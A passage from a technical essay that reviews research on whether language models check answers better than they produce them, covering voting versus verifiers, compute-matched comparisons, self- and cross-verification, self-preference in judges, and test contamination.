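The best evidence that a model is checking solutions therefore comes from questions on which the most common answer is wrong. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) describes a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted 200 times. One solution reached the correct answer, 601, and 124 gave the answer 1. When Gemini checked each solution repeatedly, it accepted the correct one 98% of the time, compared with 76% for the best-scoring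 wrong answer and 36% for the most common one. Solving the problem again would rarely have produced 601, so the verdicts must have depended on the solution itself. This is a single problem, but on it checking favored a correct answer that majority voting would have missed.

Voting also needs answers that software can match. All proofs of a theorem end with the same statement, so counting their conclusions is useless, and no two essays are alike, so each would get one vote. Two correct programs can look completely different. Software can sometimes run them on the same inputs and count the outputs, but that is rarely practical for tasks such as repairing a large software project. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an extension called Universal Self-Consistency, in which a language model picks the most consistent of several free-form answers, but this makes the baseline depend on a model's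 judgment. When software can't match the answers, experimenters usually have to use a single answer or one longer attempt as the baseline.

### Counting the cost of checking

A verifier uses computation that could instead generate more samples. If each verdict in the invented test takes as many tokens as an answer, generating three answers and checking each one uses as many tokens as generating six answers. The verifier did better than voting when both had the same number of samples, but with equal computation it gets 68.4% from three answers, while voting gets 74.2% from six.

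Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found this problem in earlier work on debate, in which copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. The earlier work compared three debating copies with a vote among three answers, although each copy wrote several answers. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, using the same number of answers for the vote as for the debate.

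| Method | Answers per question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 76.7 |
| Voting | 3 | 82.5 |
| Debate, one round | 6 | 83.2 |
| Voting | 6 | 85.3 |
| Debate, two rounds | 9 | 83.0 |
| Voting | 9 | 88.2 |

Debate scores slightly higher than a majority vote over three answers, but five points lower than a vote over nine. Counting answers rather than tokens probably favours debate, because the copies also have to process one another's answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate had helped by making answers consistent, not by correcting them. They also tested self-correction, in which one model reviews and revises its own answer. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K questions had fallen from the 95.5% it achieved with a single answer to 89.0%. Those models are long out of date, but an unequal comparison can still make a new method look better than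 it is.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, made the comparison in computation rather than answers. They studied verifiers that write out their reasoning before each verdict, and averaged several verdicts per solution. With S solutions and V verdicts on each, the cost is

C(S, V) = S(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a verdict relative to a solution. Voting has V = 0 and costs S. In their main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions, and a copy trained for verification wrote verdicts twice as long as a solution. With 32 verdicts, each checked solution cost as much as 65 unchecked ones. By number of solutions, the verifier looked efficient, because it matched voting with a quarter as many. By computation, voting was better over most of the range.

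| Model and test | Computation to match voting | Computation for the improvement shown | Improvement over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

The first two models had trained verifiers, and the other two checked their own work with only a prompt. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Beyond that point only verification still helped, so the large multiples don't mean that the extra computation would have been better used on votes. Verification helped most on difficult problems, such as those in AIME 2024, where it nearly doubled the 8B model's score with 256 times the computation.

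Singhi and colleagues also found that as the computation budget C increased, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of verdicts per solution as C^0.39. Ten times the computation should therefore go towards about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each.

The small improvements are less certain than the amount of compute needed to get them. The MATH experiments used 128 problems, so a 1.7% improvement is about two problems. QwQ-32B is the only one of the four models trained to reason at length before answering, as current models do. Its 2.5% improvement was on a 30-question competition, so it amounts to less than one question. The general pattern held across all the models, but results from one early reasoning model on one small test are weak evidence for how much checking current models would need.

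Zhao and colleagues reported much larger gains over voting, using far more checking. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each question and judged each solution up to 50 times. Each time, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. If the top solutions had nearly equal scores but disagreed, it compared each pair 100 times.

| Test | Questions | Right with one sample | Right with voting | Right with verification |
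|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second paper | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 |

The choice of baseline matters a lot on MATH. Verification got 41 more answers right than a single sample did, but voting alone got 34 more. Without the pairwise comparisons, verification got 457 right, fewer than voting. On LiveBench Reasoning, voting produced less than half of verification's improvement. All these scores come from single runs, so the AIME result in particular could easily have differed by a question or two.

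Zhao and colleagues didn't give voting and verification equal computation. A verdict on an AIME solution took about 13,000 tokens, so checking one question took about 130 million tokens and cost roughly $650. The same number of tokens would have produced nearly 16,000 more solutions at the maximum length of 8,192 tokens. But voting among 10,000 solutions did no better on AIME than voting among 50, so verification would probably still have scored higher with equal computation. On the other tests, increasing the number of votes from 200 to 1,000 changed the score by no more than two questions.

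Their verifier also became more accurate as the number of solutions grew, even when they counted only questions with at least one correct solution. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to include a clearly written correct solution, which is easier to recognise. The invented test omits this effect because its verifier accepts every correct answer with the same probability.

The tokens used by a verifier could instead go toward more votes or a longer first attempt. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) studies systems that decide, after a model has answered, whether to accept the answer or spend more computation on it. Its most important baseline was a larger budget for the first attempt. It also recommends measuring both the tokens and the delay that verifier calls add. The two can differ greatly, since a model can write 100 solutions in parallel but a verifier has to wait until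 a solution is finished.

### Weighting votes by a verifier's scores

Voting ignores the content of a solution, while picking the highest-scoring solution ignores agreement. Weighted voting uses both. If vᵢ is the verifier's score for sample i, the winner is the answer with the highest

weighted votes(a) = v₁ · 1(a₁ = a) + … + v_m · 1(a_m = a)

In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) use a version of weighted voting in which a second model estimates the chance that each step of a solution is correct, and the solution's score vᵢ is the product of those estimates. If all the scores are equal, weighted voting is the same as plain voting.

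A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives each sample a weight of 1 or 0. With many samples, an answer's total weight is then proportional to its frequency times the verifier's acceptance rate for it. On a hard question in the invented test, the trap is 12 times as common as the right answer, so the verifier can reverse the vote only if its acceptance rate is more than 12 times as high for the right answer as for the trap. Our verifier's rate is three times as high, so weighted voting levels off at 80%, the same as plain voting. For a verifier that accepted 90% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, the rate would be 18 times as high. Weighted voting would then approach 100%, compared with 87.1% for picking one accepted answer at random.

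Even a mediocre verifier can help when samples are few, because it can break ties. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) tests a lightweight verifier with a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 MATH problems. With two samples, plain voting scored 70.0%, the model's single most likely answer scored 71.0%, and voting weighted by the verifier scored 72.7%.

Such verifiers can also require little computation. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) used verifiers that score a solution directly instead of writing out their reasoning. They did worse than majority voting on their own, but combining them with voting beat voting alone by up to 5.1% on AIME 2025 with only 2% more computation. That is a far larger improvement for the added computation than Singhi and colleagues got from written verdicts.

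To isolate the verifier's contribution, an experimenter should compare the weighted vote with a plain vote among the same samples. For example, Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability that PaLM gave to the solution, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K. That was 17.6 points higher than using the single most likely answer, but plain voting reached 74.4%, so the weights did not improve accuracy.

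An overall comparison can still hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) therefore splits questions by whether the majority is right, although its verifier replaces the vote instead of weighting it. On GSM8K questions where the majority was right, voting chose correctly 99.7% of the time and the verifier only 92.7%. The verifier was still about one point ahead over all the questions in the comparison, so it must have chosen correctly on enough of the questions where the majority was wrong to make up for those losses. A user who cares about reliability might still prefer voting in this case.

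On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the same verifier cut the error rate from 24.7% under voting to 3.1%. Countdown is nearly ideal for a verifier because checking a solution takes only arithmetic. It may also be poorly suited to voting, since a puzzle can have several correct solutions that split the vote.

A verifier's contribution is harder to isolate when it guides the writing of the solutions. In Fadeeva and colleagues' method, the generator proposes up to five versions of each step, and software accepts or rejects them at random, with higher-scoring versions more likely to be accepted. One score estimates whether the step is correct, and another estimates whether the solution is likely to end in the right answer. A plain vote among the finished solutions then picks the final answer. The method was more accurate on average than plain voting,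 weighted voting and other guided searches.

However, the verifier has changed the samples, so a majority vote among them no longer shows what would have happened without the verifier. The right comparison is with a majority vote among samples generated without the verifier, using equal computation. Fadeeva and colleagues measure computation in generated tokens, which leaves out scoring. In their main experiments, the generator had 1.5 billion parameters and each of the two scoring models had about 7 billion, so scoring could easily take more computation than generating the samples.

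## Checking one's own answers and checking another model's

A model can check its own answers (self-verification) or another model's (cross-verification). Cross-verification results reflect the difference between the two models as well as any difference between solving and checking. When the verifier is larger than the generator, as in Fadeeva and colleagues' method, an improvement might mean that checking is easier than solving, or only that the larger model is better at mathematics. Self-verification removes this ambiguity because one model does both jobs.

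### When the verifier is the better solver

The hard case is the verifier described earlier that solves the question again and compares answers. Suppose a second, stronger model checks answers to the invented test this way. It answers 98% of easy questions, 80% of medium ones and 30% of hard ones correctly, and it gives the trap answer in 40% of its attempts at hard questions. The trap answer is the only wrong answer the two models ever share. The first model keeps answering each question until the second accepts its answer.

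| Group | Questions | Right, second model alone | Right, first model checked by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Medium | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| Hard | 20 | 6 | 1.2 |
| All | 100 | 79 | 81.2 |

The first model scores 58% alone, so the verification gain is 23.2 points. But the second model never examined a solution, and a user could get 21 of those points by asking it the questions directly. The other 2.2 points come from requiring the two models to agree. This removes mistakes the models don't share but favours those they do, so on the hard questions the pair does much worse than the second model alone.

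A simple control is to report the verifier's own pass@1 on the same questions. If the final accuracy is lower, the verifier would have done better by answering the questions itself. If it is higher, the pair beats either model alone, although the table shows that this can happen even when the verifier doesn't inspect the solutions. A stricter control would replace each verdict with a fresh answer from the verifier and accept the candidates that match it. Any accuracy above that level must come from something other than solving the question again. For self-verification, the first control adds no information because the verifier and generator are the same model and have the same pass@1.

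Zhou and colleagues report one such comparison on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. The small model Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time on its own and 95.4% of the time after GPT-4o filtered its answers. GPT-4o answering alone was right 95.2% of the time, so nearly all of the gain was available without any checking. However, GPT-4o wrote an average of 193 tokens as a verifier and 482 as a generator, so using it to check answers could still take fewer tokens than using it to generate them, if most answers pass at the first attempt.

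The same experiments show signs that verifiers solve the question themselves and check whether the candidate answer matches theirs. On the hardest language-reasoning questions, some of which have only three options, balanced accuracy fell below the 50% that guessing would give. Suppose a question has three options, the right one is A, and the verifier always arrives at B. It rejects every correct answer, so its recall is 0%. If the generator's wrong answers are split evenly between B and C, it rejects only the C answers, which are 50% of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates, 25%.

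### Swapping generators and verifiers

Song and colleagues separated the two roles by pairing every generator in a model family with every verifier. They used base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet post-trained to act as assistants. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen-2 on GSM8K when the verifier scored each answer by the probability it gave to the word "Correct". The verifier kept roughly the top-scoring fifth of the answers to each question.

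| Generator | Accuracy alone (%) | Gain, 0.5B verifier (points) | Gain, 1.5B verifier | Gain, 7B verifier | Gain, 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B | 48.8 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7B | 76.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| 72B | 81.7 | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the gain rises with the size of the verifier and falls with the size of the generator. This is broadly right. At the extremes, the 72-billion-parameter verifier raises the smallest generator's score by 24.9 points, while the smallest verifier lowers the largest generator's by 4.1 points.

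The largest gain comes with the smallest generator, but the resulting 51.1% is also the furthest below the 72B verifier's own pass@1 of 81.7%, by about 31 points. With the 7B generator, the same verifier reaches 87.9%, which is 6.2 points above its own pass@1 and also above the 84.1% it reaches by checking its own answers. That pair is the best evidence in the grid that checking added something, but the result depends on how the verifier gives its verdict. When it wrote a justification and a mark out of ten, the pair reached 81.7%, the same as the 72B model alone.

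Gains fall down each column partly because a stronger generator leaves fewer mistakes to remove. To allow for this, we can divide each gain by the generator's error rate. The 72B verifier then achieves 34% of the possible gain with the 0.5B generator, 42% with the 1.5B and 49% with the 7B, but only 13% on its own answers. Keeping a fifth of the answers limits the gains for the weaker generators, since on many questions less than a fifth of their answers are right. The 7B model is only five points less accurate than the 72B model, which seems too small a difference to explain the drop from 49% to 13%, so checking its own answers appears to be harder for the 72B model.

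### Relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues looked for this effect across their 37 models, 21 of them post-trained and 16 base. (They count only 12 base models when describing their set-up, because they leave out four from the Llama family.) The models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Three of the nine benchmarks are puzzles that the researchers generated themselves: Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, products of four-by-four matrices, and 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The others are GSM8K, four decades of AIME problems, GPQA, a test of common sense, and the science and social-science parts of MMLU, a large exam-style test.

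In one study, models checked their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. Gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own answers, a little larger within families, and largest across families. Better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall, but they gained no more than weaker solvers from checking their own answers. They were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

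Lu and colleagues tested whether resemblance was responsible by turning each model's solutions into vectors that represent their content and measuring how closely two models' vectors aligned. The 12 models from their resampling test form 144 pairs, of which 12 are models checking themselves, 24 are relatives and 108 are from different families. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. A second measure of similarity, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the generator's text, also linked greater similarity to more false acceptances. Within families, though, the gain rose very slightly with similarity on that measure, so the evidence that resemblance lowers the gain comes from the cross-family pairs.

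Post-training widened the difference between self-verification and cross-family verification. It raised accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. Both families then accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification, but both, especially Qwen3, gained more from checking other families' answers. Lu and colleagues count a base model and its post-trained version as separate families, so some of the cross-family results come from a post-trained model checking its own base model's answers.

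Their practical advice is to choose a verifier that "thinks differently" from the generator, but the averages behind it compare generators of different strengths. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong generator, while many of the generators it checks from other families are weaker, which leaves more room for a gain and may make the mistakes easier to see. Some of the advantage of cross-family checking could therefore come from the generators' weakness rather than their unfamiliarity.

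### Difficulty, generator strength and verifier strength

Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier's ability to catch errors depends heavily on the generator's strength. They tested 14 open models and GPT-4o as both generators and verifiers on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. At the latter's false positive rate of 83%, a verifier's acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is right by only 1.2, even if the verifier accepted every correct answer.

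This drop came with a change in the kinds of mistakes, as weaker generators more often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic errors or failed to give a final answer. Harder questions don't explain the drop, because the comparison used only questions that every generator had got wrong at least once, with one wrong answer from each.

One problem asks for the chance that two numbers, each picked at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly, then added up all of them and answered 100%. Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier, caught the contradiction and worked out the right answer, 13/18. GPT-4o overlooked the case in which both numbers are 2 and answered 25/36. Its later steps were all consistent with that mistake, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted the answer. A verifier that solved the problem afresh would probably have rejected both answers, so Qwen2.5-72B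 must have followed the candidate's argument at least some of the time.

Generator strength had a much smaller effect on recall, which was mostly above 70% and rose somewhat with stronger generators. Question difficulty mainly affected recall and had no clear effect on the share of wrong answers rejected, except for two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each verdict. These two rejected a larger share of wrong answers on easier questions but, like the other verifiers, they had more trouble rejecting wrong answers from strong generators.

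The verifier's own problem-solving ability matters most on questions of medium difficulty, where its balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with its pass@1 (correlation above 0.9). On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% however good the verifier was at solving. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points. Controlling for a verifier's pass@1 is therefore useful, but pass@1 doesn't fully predict how well it checks answers.

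On the same 181 problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's accuracy lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5, because the smaller model made mistakes that GPT-4o could find. With strong generators, replacing the small verifier Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o made little difference, and neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

### Accepting one's own mistakes

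A test of whether models favour their own mistakes has to account for some verifiers being lenient and some generators making mistakes that are hard to spot. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) accounted for both in *Verification Mirage*, which tested six small vision-language models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much the odds of accepting a wrong answer rose when the verifier had written it.

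Every model had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer when the answer was its own, by factors of 2.32 to 8.53. With those increases, a verifier that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own. On average across the six models and five datasets, verifiers accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

This can happen even when a model does not recognise its own writing. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing the wrong answer, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the mistake or were compatible with it. On a hard question in the invented test, a generator that checks its answer by solving the question again and seeing whether the two answers match accepts 60% of trap answers and 5% of right ones. As a result, only 0.7% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 5% of all the answers it generates.

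Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower check. They took cases in which the accepted answer and a fresh answer disagreed, reduced the disagreement to one visible detail, and had the model report that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the false acceptances and overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. The model needed an easier question than the original one, in addition to having the candidate answer hidden.

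The size of the own-mistake effect is less certain than those odds suggest. A model has failed every question behind its own mistakes, but it can answer some of the questions that other models got wrong. Adjusting for how lenient each verifier is and how subtle each generator's mistakes are may not remove that difference. To control for it, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases in which a judge choosing between two answers had written the worse one. They replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how often the judge chose the replacement.

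Across 16 models and nine datasets, judges supported the replacement answers 89.6% as much as their own. Most of what earlier work had called self-preference therefore came from judges evaluating questions they could not answer. However, on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the excess support for a judge's own answer was about zero for Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, but 4.9 points for the 7B model, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that stronger models are worse at catching their own mistakes.

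The reason a model accepts its own wrong answer matters mainly for choosing another verifier, since with self-verification the error gets through either way. If shared failures are the main problem, a model from a different family will help only on questions where it doesn't fail in the same way. The best way to find out how often the two models fail alike is to compare their wrong answers.

### Does the gap grow or disappear?

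Song and colleagues report that self-verification improves with scale. With written scores, the relative gap rose by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though that amount differed between model families. Lu and colleagues found almost no gain from self-verification in Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families they tested.

Much of this conflict comes from the choice of measure. Lu and colleagues measure gains in points, while Song's trend appears in the relative gap, which divides each question's gain by its remaining room for improvement. Here are both measures for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, when each model gave its own answers a written score and kept those scoring 8 or more.

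| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy alone (%) | Gain (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.5B | 48.8 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| 7B | 76.4 | 2.0 | 13.7 |
| 72B | 81.7 | 2.1 | 14.3 |

From 1.5B parameters upwards, the relative gap keeps rising, but Song and colleagues note that the plain gap, the gain in points, does not. A larger model can therefore be better at checking relative to the mistakes it has left, even if checking adds no more correct answers than it does for a smaller model.

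The two studies also used different kinds of model. Song and colleagues used base models for their main results because post-training adds complications. When they tried post-trained models, the trend was absent in Qwen-1.5-Chat and Qwen-2.5-Instruct. It appeared in Llama-2-Chat, but with only three models to fit. So Lu and colleagues found little gain in post-trained models, where Song's trend was already unreliable. This still doesn't explain why the gain in the newest families was close to zero instead of two or three points.

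### Checking inside the answer

Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while answering, so a separate check would find few remaining errors. To test this, they searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

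The four families in this comparison also differ in accuracy, training and answer length. A longer answer has more chances to contain "wait", and the word does not prove that the model checked its work or that a check changed anything. A model could check a result by substituting it back into an equation without using any phrase on the list. Lu and colleagues also limited answers to 8,192 tokens and discarded those without a final answer in the required form, which may have removed some of the longest attempts by the models that check most.

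In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what such checks achieve. They collected 3,427 answers to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and a 7B DeepSeek model that Lu and colleagues also tested. They used a language model to mark every possible final answer in the reasoning, and counted everything after the first one as reflection. Software then compared each new answer with the one before.

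More than 90% of reflections kept the same answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and made the final answer 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than the first.

A gain that small is compatible with Lu and colleagues' explanation, because the gain it has to account for is also small. Three of the four Qwen-2 models gained between 2.0 and 2.8 points by scoring their own answers. The models and tests differ, so the similarity is only suggestive, but it does show that internal checks needn't correct many answers to make the improvement that a separate check would otherwise have made. Kang and colleagues also could not count checks on intermediate steps before the first answer appeared, so the full effect of internal checking could be larger.

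Training a model on solutions that include reflections, or checks of earlier answers, can make its first answers more accurate. Kang and colleagues trained two older models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first appearance of an answer to the sixth, keeping the total number of tokens equal. The models trained on the longest reflections were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Of that, 3.75 points came from more accurate first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

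*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) goes further by training models only to judge their own solutions. These models became about as accurate at answering as models trained only to answer, and their reasoning was much shorter. One of the three, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, did better on all six benchmarks. The benefit of learning to check can evidently appear entirely in a model's pass@1.

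### Closed or hidden

In the earlier invented test, selection by the verifier raised the number of correct answers from 58 to 70. Suppose the generator learns to do the verifier's work within a single answer, so that its pass@1 rises to 70%. If a second check by the same model finds nothing more, the verification gain falls from 12 points to zero, even though the model is as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as before.

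Whether the gap has closed therefore depends on how it is defined. The gain from adding a separate check has disappeared, and measuring that gain is enough for someone deciding whether to add one. But the difference between the model's ability to solve problems and its ability to check answers may be as large as ever. That difference is now harder to measure because pass@1 no longer describes answers produced without checking.

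An experimenter can still use accuracy at the first answer in the reasoning as a substitute for pass@1 without checking, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments. If a model is right 70% of the time at its first answer and 73% at its last, and a separate check raises that to 73.5%, the experimenter can report gains of 3 points within the response and half a point outside it. The two-test difference is another option, since it uses candidates that the experimenter supplies.

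Neither method recovers the original quantity. A model that has learned to reflect may choose its first answer less carefully than one that gets a single try, which would exaggerate the internal gain. Checks on earlier steps would understate it, because they improve the first answer before it is measured. In the two-test difference, a model that reasons before its verdict can solve the problem itself, so the checking score, like the solving score, reflects both abilities. A better test of Lu and colleagues' explanation would be to stop reasoning models at their first answer and measure whether a separate self-check then produces a larger gain. If it didn't, some other cause, such as shared mistakes, would have to explain why self-verification adds so little.

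### Evidence from newer models

The models in Lu's and Zhou's studies are now well behind the best available, but newer results cover parts of the question. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 62.1 on a version of balanced accuracy, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 54.0 and Kimi K3 at 53.4. None came close to perfect agreement with the correct verdicts.

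The models' checks were usually too strict, whereas Jin and colleagues found leniency. They accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. When a check didn't accept a valid solution, it usually failed it explicitly rather than giving no verdict. Average recall was lowest, at 27.7%, when the check had to inspect the state that the agent had left behind, and highest, at 79.2%, for the agent's calls to software tools. Writing a check in advance differs from reading a finished solution, since the check may accept only one of several valid ways to do the task. So these figures don't show that new models have become strict judges of their own answers, but they do show that being good at solving tasks hasn't made models reliable at checking solutions.

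Studies also disagree about factual questions. Song and colleagues found gains of less than one point when Qwen-2 models checked their own answers to trivia questions, and concluded that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as producing it. Lu and colleagues likewise found smaller gains on knowledge tests than on mathematics and logic. But in experiments with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues found that a gap appeared reliably within a certain range of exposure to each fact in training, though not outside it. They also found support for this in current flagship models. Some of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different quantities, and a large two-test difference doesn't guarantee a verification gain.

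On agent tasks, a good verifier still has many successful attempts to pick out. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the attempts of all the systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, and found at least one success on 98.9% of the tasks. That figure is the ceiling for a verifier choosing among the attempts of many different agents. The ceiling would be lower for a single model checking only its own attempts.

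## Contamination and unequal exposure to the test material

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It can make a generation-verification gap look smaller or larger, depending on which model was trained on the answers and how well it memorized them. Models' training data also differs in how often it includes a particular fact or kind of checking, and this changes the gap even without contamination.

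### How memory changes a gap

The table shows how the verification gain on the invented test changes when one of the models has seen some of the answers. As before, the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. The generator keeps answering until the verifier accepts an answer.

| What the models remember | Pass@1 (%) | Accuracy after selection (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
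| Nothing | 58.0 | 70.9 | 12.9 |
| Generator knows 15 of the medium answers by heart | 67.0 | 75.9 | 8.9 |
| Generator half-remembers the 20 hard answers | 65.0 | 81.5 | 16.5 |
| Verifier knows 10 of the hard answers by heart | 58.0 | 79.6 | 21.6 |

In the second row, the generator always answers the 15 leaked questions correctly. The verifier previously added 26.7 points on each of them but now has no errors to correct, so it looks four points worse even though it hasn't changed. The selection shortfall on those questions also drops to zero.

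Weaker memorization can instead raise the gain. In the third row, the generator has seen the hard answers just often enough to give them 40% of the time rather than 5%. This is close to the accuracy at which this verifier adds the most, about 37%.

In the last row, the generator's training data is clean, but the verifier's includes the answers to ten of the hard questions, and it accepts only candidates that match them. The system now answers all ten correctly, compared with an expected 1.4 before. On a fresh test, the same verifier would add only 12.9 points, because it is no better at checking reasoning.

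When a model checks its own answers, both effects are present at once. A model that remembers the answers perfectly will generate and verify them correctly, so it shows no gap. A model that remembers an answer well enough to recognise it but not to produce it shows a gap that has nothing to do with following an argument. Most experimenters grade only final answers, so their scores can't distinguish recognising an answer from following the argument for it. One test would be to give the verifier correct final answers with flawed working. A verifier that compares candidates with a remembered answer would accept them.

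### Evidence from mathematics tests

Many gap studies use MATH or its 500-problem subset, MATH-500. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that models had seen these problems in training. The researchers cut each problem short, had a model continue the text, and counted how often it reproduced the missing part word for word. The following percentages are for models given the first 60% of each problem.

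| Problem set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One problem asks for how many integers n greater than 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the words up to "is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question and correctly answered 7. Llama made up a different question about divisors.

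When given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of them, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen models, the figures were 2.0% for Qwen and 1.0% for Llama. A model usually can't work out the answer to an incomplete question, so these results are strong evidence of contamination.

The two AIME competitions show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 2024 problems, which were public before Qwen2.5 was released, and none of the 2025 problems, which came out afterward. Lu and colleagues say that AIME may be an outlier among their benchmarks because of contamination.

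Several of the studies described earlier used the affected models and tests. Singhi and colleagues measured the benefit of verification for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, and Song and colleagues included Qwen-2.5 on MATH in their scaling results. The completion test can't show whether those gaps are too large or too small. An experimenter could compute the gap separately for problems the model can and can't complete, although the problems people copy most often online may also be easier, which would confound the comparison.

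Contamination can also produce gains that look like the benefit of training on a verifier's judgments. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the usual rewards with useless ones. One version rewarded answers at random, with probability one half, and another rewarded the model for agreeing with majority answers that were wrong. Both raised accuracy on MATH-500, whereas the same procedures did little for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or made it worse.

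Wu and colleagues then built RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations, so no model can have seen the problems before. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve accuracy, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that the useless rewards had worked on MATH-500 by bringing out memorised answers.

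I find the evidence of memorisation more convincing than this explanation of the rewards.

When Wu's team left out the chat template, the fixed markers that normally surround a user's message, the original Qwen model already scored about as high on MATH-500 as the trained model. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from adapting to the template. Besides being uncontaminated, RandomCalculation also differs from MATH-500 because it contains long calculations instead of problems stated in words.

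Even so, the experiment is a reason for caution about self-training results such as those of Shafayat and colleagues, who trained models on majority answers. If rewards that are wrong by design can also raise the score, improvement on a contaminated test isn't good evidence that voting verified anything. A later study, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), examines how this kind of training activates memorised shortcuts inside a model.

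### Facts that a model can check but not produce

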